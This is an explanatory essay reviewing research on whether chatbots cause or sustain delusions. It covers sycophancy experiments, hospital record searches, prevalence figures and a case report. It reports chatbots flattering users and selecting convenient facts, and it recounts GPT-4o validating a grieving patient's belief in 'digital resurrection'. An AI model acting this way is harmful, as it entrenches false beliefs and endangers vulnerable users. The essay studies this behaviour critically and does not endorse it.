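Batista and Griffiths predicted mathematically that flattery makes people surer without making them more accurate. They tested this with a puzzle in which participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but someone might guess that each number is two more than the last. If the chatbot then offered 8, 10, 12, it would seem to confirm that guess.

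| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. It could do this without saying anything false, because 8, 10, 12 does follow the rule. The experiment therefore gives some evidence from people of the danger Chandra and colleagues found in a chatbot that selects convenient truths.

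The default chatbot raised confidence by only about five points, though. The dramatic contrast in the table comes from the random sequences, which quickly showed people that their guesses were wrong. So the main harm was that the default chatbot deprived people of evidence that would have corrected them. (People in the random group were also more likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating, at 16.1% compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which makes the exact gap less reliable.)

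A fifth version of the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to pick. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did no more damage than the default behaviour. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that a one-sided choice of facts changed people's attitudes, while validation increased their enjoyment. A company that removed the compliments but kept the one-sided evidence might make its chatbot less pleasant without making it much safer.

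*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) also found that a less sycophantic chatbot led novices to change more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. The novices solved problems using a chatbot with high or low sycophancy, and took a quiz on the subject before and after. The statistical test used 576 pairs of quiz answers, many from the same people, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

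### How far these experiments are from a delusion

None of these experiments resembles a delusional spiral very closely. Most involved a single sitting, and Batista and Griffiths's participants took about five minutes. The participants were ordinary adults, and the questions were ones on which a sensible person could be wrong. Beliefs of that kind, such as who started an argument, can change in an afternoon, but a clinical delusion by definition resists evidence.

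*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment, in which 1,400 American adults were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, often about an unwise choice such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Over time, sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. The study did not measure delusions, but the finding is relevant because isolation is one of the suspected risk factors. If a chatbot draws someone away from friends, that person also loses the people most likely to tell them they are wrong.

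Researchers have also used surveys to study people at risk of psychosis. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) looked for associations between people's risk of psychosis, their use of AI and interactions that might involve delusions. They collected all the answers at one time, so the survey can't show whether chatbot use or unusual beliefs came first.

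Simulations avoid risk to patients by not involving them. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), language models played both user and chatbot in 300 conversations. Paranoia in either side's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. This shows that two language models can make each other sound more paranoid, but it is weak evidence of how a person would react.

No ethics board should let researchers reinforce the delusions of people prone to psychosis to see how many get worse. But a trial could give such people either their usual chatbot or one trained to respond more carefully, and check whether the second group recovers sooner. There is some reason to think a chatbot could help. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which, like delusions, resist ordinary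 argument.

### Searching medical records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI and searched the centre's records to see how common such delusions were. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the records covered 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026.

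In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched patient records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and discarded records that weren't about AI or in which the main diagnosis didn't include psychosis. Three raters read the notes on the remaining 73 patients. They judged that 28 had AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use, and that 17 had used AI without any apparent effect on their illness. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot.

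Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. However, the raters decided that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and was merely the subject of the delusion in six, which suggests that chatbots were not usually making healthy people psychotic. Коммерсантъ's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the study, says that the chatbot set off the symptoms in three of the remaining four cases and helped to write the delusional story in the other.

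A first episode of psychosis can begin before the patient opens a chatbot. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers". On that account, they turn to the chatbot because they are already ill, and it then gives them a bad explanation. The AI psychosis group was also younger than the others, according to Коммерсантъ, and younger patients are more likely to be having a first episode and probably more likely to use chatbots. The 61% figure is based on only 28 patients, so its margin of error is about 18 points.

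The researchers note that 24 of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after that date, so there seems to have been an increase. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to hear about AI psychosis and may have recorded more about their patients' chatbot use. "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for just over half of the 28 cases, so the search doesn't show that most of the patients were using GPT-4o.

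Neuroscience News reports similar results from Denmark, where researchers at Aarhus University screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 38 whose condition chatbots appeared to have worsened. These cases included delusions, suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Søren Østergaard, the psychiatrist who warned in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions, told PsyPost that this was only "the tip of the iceberg", because doctors in that hospital system don't routinely ask about chatbots. He may well be right that cases were missed, but the records don't establish that chatbots were responsible, since some of these patients might have got worse anyway.

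### A patient who relapsed

Case reports cover far fewer people in much more detail. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and was taking a prescribed stimulant. She had never been psychotic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After 36 hours awake on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether he had left behind an AI version of himself.

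She stayed up another night talking to ChatGPT. At one point it told her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him. The delusions disappeared with treatment, and she went home after seven days.

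Her delusions came back three months later. By then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had again lost sleep, this time while travelling. She was also using ChatGPT again, which now ran GPT-5 and which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say this second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

Her two episodes suggest different causes. The logs from the first show a chatbot helping to build a delusion, and unlike most patients' notes, they record what it wrote before she reached hospital. The second suggests that sleep loss, a stimulant and her illness could produce much the same delusion with little help from a chatbot. Neither episode establishes the cause, because a delusion may return more easily once someone has had it, and the first night might have gone differently if the chatbot had simply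 told her to sleep.

Other case reports have similar complications. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, describe AI psychosis in a patient who also had psychosis caused by a drug or other substance. The table of cases in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review from July 2026, lists a letter by experts as "Case 21" and a review of other research as "Case 22", so the number of entries is not a reliable count of patients.

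### What the prevalence figures count

According to OpenAI, 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations that contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. OpenAI counted these signs whatever their cause, so the figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 person in 300, and people who have it use ChatGPT too, so a figure of 0.07% would be unsurprising even if the chatbot had never harmed anyone. The count could also miss people like Allan Brooks, because an automatic detector might not flag his messages about mathematics as signs of psychosis.

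The American Psychological Association surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists in April 2026. *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that 15% of them said patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions, and 36% said patients had come to depend on a chatbot. These are percentages of psychologists, so the share of patients affected could be much smaller. If each psychologist saw 50 patients and 15% had one such case, 0.3% of patients would be affected. "Distorted thinking" is also a much broader category than delusion, and might include a depressed person's conviction that everybody dislikes them.

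The two hospital studies used other definitions. Vanderbilt's 28 cases are 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care there, whether or not they used a chatbot. The Danish cases are about 0.07% of patients, which matches OpenAI's percentage only by coincidence.

Individual clinicians' impressions vary just as much. John Torous, a psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, expected a wave of such patients in Boston but never saw one, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). Keith Sakata, in San Francisco, wrote on social media that he had seen a dozen people hospitalized after losing touch with reality because of AI, according to the Health Journalism Glossary entry *AI Psychosis*. Both accounts may be accurate for the wards where each man works.

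To estimate how many delusions chatbots cause, researchers would need to follow a large group of people who weren't delusional at the start, record their chatbot use, and compare the number of new delusions among similar people who used chatbots heavily, lightly or not at all. Even then, they would have to account for the possibility that early illness leads people to use chatbots more.

### Vulnerable people and chatbots

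Many psychiatrists suspect that the people who develop these delusions were already vulnerable to psychosis. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the chair of psychiatry there explains that psychosis often starts when a person with an underlying vulnerability goes through something stressful, such as a first experience with a strong drug, a breakup or a death. The same article cites RAND data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, use generative AI for mental health advice. Many young people will therefore have a first episode while using a chatbot, purely by chance.

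Press reports rarely contain enough medical history to rule out other causes. Torous warns that they may leave out a family history of schizophrenia, and that even where AI seems to have set off new symptoms, the person has often been staying up all night and avoiding other people. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, reviewed 20 press accounts for *The Lancet Psychiatry*. He concluded that chatbots can validate or amplify delusions, especially in vulnerable users, but that it is unclear whether they can cause psychosis in people who aren't already vulnerable, as quoted in *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă* by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV.

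Nielsen and Osler add that the delusions are mostly familiar. Long before chatbots, people believed that they were prophets or that a distant stranger loved them, and machines have often featured in such beliefs. Some patients think that the television is talking to them, but people don't conclude from this that television causes psychosis.

The television comparison also shows a limit of the vulnerability explanation. Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but a chatbot really is. It can also answer a patient's doubts, as it did for Ms. A. Illness, drugs or lack of sleep may start a delusion that would otherwise have faded in a week, and a chatbot that keeps supplying evidence for it may sustain it for months. *The Dynamics of Delusion* suggests that chatbots could turn harmless odd ideas into clinical delusions by making people think about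 the ideas more and believe them more firmly.

Chatbots could do great harm by sustaining delusions, even if they never started one. If they doubled the length of the average delusional episode, about twice as many people would be delusional at any given time, even with no increase in the number falling ill. The Vanderbilt raters most often judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, which fits the idea that chatbots sustain delusions. But they relied on doctors' notes, and a symptom that existed before the patient reached hospital could still have begun during a chat.

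Chatbot use can also contribute to sleep loss and isolation. Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day on his conversation, which leaves little time for sleep or friends. If a chatbot keeps someone awake and the lack of sleep makes them psychotic, the chatbot is still part of the cause. Mania can also come first, leaving a person sleepless, talkative and delighted to find a chatbot that always replies. Ms. A's first sleepless stretch came from her job, before she had ever opened ChatGPT, but she spent the second night using it.

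The dates of patients' first symptoms and heavy chatbot use could help to separate these possibilities. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. If the first strange ideas appear in the medical record before the heavy chatbot use, the chatbot probably didn't start them. If heavy use comes first, the chatbot could be a cause, though the earliest symptoms of psychosis can go unrecorded for months.

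### The amplification spiral

Psychiatrists at King's College London and Germany's Protestant University of Applied Sciences have proposed a mechanism they call the "amplification spiral". *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) explains that it combines chatbots' tendencies to avoid contradicting people, copy the way they speak, and produce highly personalized replies. The psychiatrists argue that these tendencies together may lead a chatbot to build on a false belief with the user. Marc Augustin, one of the psychiatrists, told The Wall Street Journal (in an article also published by Hindustan Times) that mirroring and personalization make people feel that they are talking "not to a system, but to someone".

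Sycophancy is the best-supported explanation. Experiments by Cheng and by Rathje show that it can make people more certain, at least compared with criticism. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest, however, that useful information can outweigh this effect. None of these experiments involved delusions.

There is less evidence for an effect of language mirroring. People build rapport by matching each other's words and phrasing, and Hindustan Times mentions recent research in which AI models adapted significantly to users' conversational style. This research doesn't show that mirroring makes chatbots' claims more convincing. The nearest test is Cheng's comparison of warm and neutral replies, in which style made no difference to people's judgments. A warm style isn't the same as the user's own style, so mirroring could still have an effect.

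Hyperpersonalization is harder to assess because it overlaps with the other two. Hindustan Times cites a study suggesting that content personalized over long conversations can strengthen people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Augustin points to research in which chatbots rephrased and extended users' statements, then told the users that they were unique and that their ideas had great implications. He thinks "sycophancy alone cannot account for" this. But calling someone unique is also flattery. To show that personalization adds anything, researchers would have to compare flattery that uses facts about the person with equally strong flattery that doesn't.

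The claim that the three habits are worse in combination has the least evidence, since the experiments on people varied sycophancy alone or with one other feature. Researchers could test it using a harmless misconception instead of a delusion. They could compare eight versions of a chatbot, covering every combination of agreeing with the user, copying the user's style and using personal details. If the claim is right, people who talk to the version with all three habits should become more certain of the misconception than the separate effects of each habit would predict.
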